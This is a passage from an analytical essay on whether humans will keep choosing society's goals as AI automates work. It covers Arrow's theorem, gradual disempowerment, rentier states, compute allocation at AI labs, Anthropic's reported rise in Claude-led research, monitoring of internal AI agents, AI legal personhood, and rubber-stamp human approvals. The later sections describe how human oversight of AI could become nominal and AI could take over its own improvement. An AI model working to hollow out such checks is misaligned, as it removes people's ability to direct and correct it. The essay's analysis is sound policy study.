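Some of the people who check the machines have to study what the machines are doing, which perhaps no one fully understands. Others have to explain it to the decision-makers and then turn many conflicting opinions into new instructions. Machines can help, but people have to guide those machines too. A dictatorship needs to consult only a few people, while nearly all citizens would take part in what Francois calls an inclusive society, where everyone shares the income from the machines and has a say in their goals. He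 therefore expects the most human work in the most inclusive societies.

Francois also argues that no machine, however clever, could settle the objective once and for all. He cites a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 about combining individual rankings into a group ranking. According to the theorem, when there are three or more options, no method can handle every set of individual rankings while also following any unanimous preference, ranking any two options using only how people rank those two, and preventing one person from dictating the result.

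### From "must decide" to "will decide"

Arrow's theorem gives Francois no reason to prefer people to machines, because it applies equally to methods run by either. A machine's objective also does not have to be fixed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building machines that treat human wishes as uncertain and keep learning about them. Such a machine might learn by 2050 that people had come to care about animals. Someone would still have to decide whose wishes count and how to weigh them, but that is a much smaller job than the one Francois describes.

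A better reason to leave the goals to people is that a society belongs to its members. They may have a right to choose its direction even if a machine could predict their vote perfectly. Francois turns this argument about what ought to happen into a forecast when he says that societies won't be willing to let the machines continue without human direction. But societies often put off decisions they ought to make. The EU took 25 years to revise its 2001 law on modified crops, although plant science changed much sooner, and the old rules applied in the meantime. Machines could likewise go on pursuing the objective of 2035 until people agreed on a new one.

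Francois himself gives ownership as another reason for doubt. The last people to invent machines before machines take over inventing could claim the income from everything that follows. Sharing that income would no longer discourage invention, because the inventors would be machines. But the owners would probably resist, and the countries that protect private property most strongly may build such machines first and then find it hardest to share them. Francois points out that the Soviet elite, even without robots, ruled for decades after it had lost the public's cooperation. In a country like that, a very small group of people would still choose the goals.

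Even in an inclusive society, choosing goals might not slow technology much. The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target once a year, and the bank changes interest rates without asking the government again. If citizens revised the machines' objective every few years, the machines might produce thousands of inventions between revisions. The human decision would be a bottleneck only if machines had to stop and wait for it.

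### Institutions that no longer need people

Francois assumes that some societies will be inclusive. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why any society is inclusive. They think governments and markets serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people to function. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, and household spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Following the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and his co-authors attribute much of the spread of public schooling and political rights to governments' need for these people.

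AI could gradually remove the need for human permission, without any machine trying to take power. Firms that check every AI decision would be slower than those that check only a few, and might go out of business. Governments would face similar pressure from rival states. The American government now gets more than four fifths of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes. As machines replaced workers, taxes on wages would shrink and governments would rely more on taxing AI companies, so politicians would lose less by ignoring the public. Elections could continue, but the winners might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

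Kulveit and colleagues warn that obvious remedies, such as taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, may only move the problem, because people would come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. They compare this to *rentier states*, which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and can neglect their citizens. Luke Drago, who wrote the reply to the Mechanize essay, and his co-founder Rudolf Laine call the same danger the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that is said to afflict such countries.

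Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them, and to spread them widely. They accept that few people will be able to compete with AI in the long run, but hope to keep people economically useful for at least a few more years so that more of them can acquire a stake in the AI economy. They also want better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, because they expect a disaster to push governments into concentrating control of AI in a few hands. For the same reason, they distrust global pauses, which some advocates of deliberate limits favour.

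If these arguments are right, a permit requirement could remain in law but no longer delay anything. Suppose a planning board votes on every new factory, but the town depends on taxes from existing factories, and an AI system writes both the applications and the advice the board receives. The board could legally reject a factory, but it would have little reason to and no independent way to tell when it should.

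### Oil money, pensions and the vote

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Voters who begin to lose influence would still have some, and could use it to slow AI down or change who owns it before their votes stopped counting. Kulveit and his co-authors reply that AI companies would meanwhile be using their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion. The outcome would depend on which happened faster, and nobody has good evidence on that.

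The evidence on whether oil weakens democracy is mixed. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, using data that went back to 1800, found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make countries less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy from about 1980, after governments had taken over profits that used to go to foreign companies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. This suggests that the rules for sharing AI income would be safer if countries settled them early.

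Alaska, a smaller test, has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help balance the budget, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who promised to restore the full amount, but he couldn't consistently get the legislature to agree. Residents' claim to the money was weaker than many had thought, though politicians still had to compete for their votes.

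Pensioners are perhaps the best evidence that governments look after people they don't need. Most have stopped working, yet Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve them, account for about a third of American federal spending. Older people vote in large numbers, and younger voters expect to be old one day. However, pensioners live among workers the government does depend on. No state has yet been able to do without the work of nearly all its people, since even the richest oil monarchy needs people to staff its police.

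### Who divides the computing power

AI companies are a good place to look for early signs of machines allocating resources, because they use more AI in their own work than almost anyone else. At these companies, people still allocate computing power, the most contested resource. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2025 that the company's top executives divided computing power between research and products, and that the heads of research then allocated the research share.

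Companies can change such decisions without much notice. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in 2024, after OpenAI had broken up the team, that the team never got that much and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. People made all these decisions, but hardly anyone outside the company had a say in them.

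Anthropic reports that in one sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* explains that these are low estimates, because the company counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. Outsiders can't easily check the split. According to Globaia, a group that publishes data visualisations, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had planned to examine it, but Anthropic dropped that part of the review before METR reached any conclusions.

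Governments could also influence the division. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. If a company crossed one, policy would encourage it to move computing power and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, which takes evidence from inside the companies to measure. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The meaning of "led" here comes from a scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026).

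| Level | How people and AI share a task |
|---|---|
| 0 | People do it without AI |
| 1 | AI helps occasionally, for example by looking something up |
| 2 | People do most of it, and AI speeds up some parts |
| 3 | AI does large parts while a person directs it closely |
| 4 ("leads") | AI does most of it from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | AI does it with little or no human involvement |

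Anthropic divided its work into 378 kinds of task, which Claude rated each month using Slack messages and other internal records. According to Globaia, the share at level 4 rose from 1% in March to 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and then 26% in August. By then, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5.

When Anthropic compared these ratings with its staff's, they matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two employees who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. The 26% figure is rough because it depends on how raters distinguish level 3 from level 4. The rise since February is more reliable, unless the raters' standards changed a great deal in those six months.

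Epoch AI has rated 62 tasks at leading AI companies on the same scale. AI already leads in writing and reviewing code and in launching training runs. Choosing what to work on, allocating computing power and deciding what to release are at level 1. But the ratings are best guesses about usual practice, so they don't show that AI would be bad at these decisions. In one internal experiment at Anthropic, Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

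Human approval doesn't seem to be slowing Anthropic down much. METR estimated in November that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. Researchers remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next year. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, which makes it hard to check.

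Staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive with it, far more than the 1.9-fold speedup. They may have overestimated how much it helped. But if they were even half right, something else was limiting progress, such as the computing power for experiments or the time people need to check results. If human checks are the limit, AI may soon take them over, since AI companies already let AI lead much of their code review. Anthropic has described a scenario in which AI fully takes over improving itself and only computing power limits the pace, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

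### What an AI system can own or sign

An AI system can't own property under current law in the United States or any other major economy. Only legal persons can, meaning humans and organisations such as companies and governments. Whatever an AI system earns belongs to the person or company that runs it. An AI system can't hold a permit either. The US Clean Air Act applies to "persons", a term that covers companies and public bodies but not software. A company that wants an operating permit for a major source of pollution must have a responsible official certify, after reasonable inquiry, that the application is true.

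Under a model law from 1999 that nearly every American state has adopted, two parties' computer programs can form a binding contract even if no person looked at the terms. The contract binds the people or companies that used the programs. An AI system can therefore already buy land or electricity for its owner without anyone reviewing the deal, if the owner has authorised it to.

Some legislators want to prevent AI from ever gaining rights of its own. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and forbid AI systems to own land, bank accounts or intellectual property, to manage a company, or to marry. In 2022 a US federal appeals court similarly ruled that only a human being can be named as the inventor on a patent.

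These rules protect human ownership much better than they protect human decision-making. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a human being but lets directors rely in good faith on expert reports. A board could spend years approving whatever its AI system recommended and still satisfy the requirement. The rules do give courts someone to hold responsible, which may make directors more careful.

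### Decisions and signatures

A person who approves something makes a real decision only if she has enough time to consider it, understands the consequences, and could refuse without ruining herself or the people she represents.

People already approve many decisions too quickly to have considered them. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after a computer program flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system helped it pay doctors faster. If the figures are right, the doctors signed nearly all of these refusals without judging the claims themselves.

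Faster machines make it harder for officials to avoid either delaying applications or signing them with little review. Suppose five officials can each spend 1,500 hours a year on applications, and a careful decision takes 30 hours of work in total. They can decide 250 applications a year. If AI helps companies submit 10,000, the officials can make most of them wait, or they can remove the human bottleneck by giving each one only 45 minutes.

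People can save time by approving rules instead of single actions. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Reviewing each for one second would take a person about 32 years without sleep. Software screens every action instead, and it blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 that month. People review the blocked actions within a week. Each week they also receive about 50 of the most serious cases from a separate check. This can give people real control if they choose the rules well and look at enough ordinary cases to find what the rules miss.

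A minister can understand a proposed power station well enough to approve it without being able to design a turbine, provided she knows what it will cost, who it may harm and what the alternatives are. She also needs advice from someone who didn't write the proposal. An agency could test whether its reviewers provide protection or only add delay by putting a few applications with known faults in the queue and counting how many they catch.

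The ability to refuse depends mostly on the consequences of refusing. Tucson could turn down a data centre because the city could manage without it. A company whose rivals all let AI make decisions faster may not have that freedom. In September 2026 Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay calling for government regulation and a slowdown across the AI industry, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. He could have tried to slow his own company first, but it would then have risked falling behind competitors that carried on. President Trump rejected the idea of new rules. A rule that applied to every competitor would have made it much easier for any one of them to refuse.
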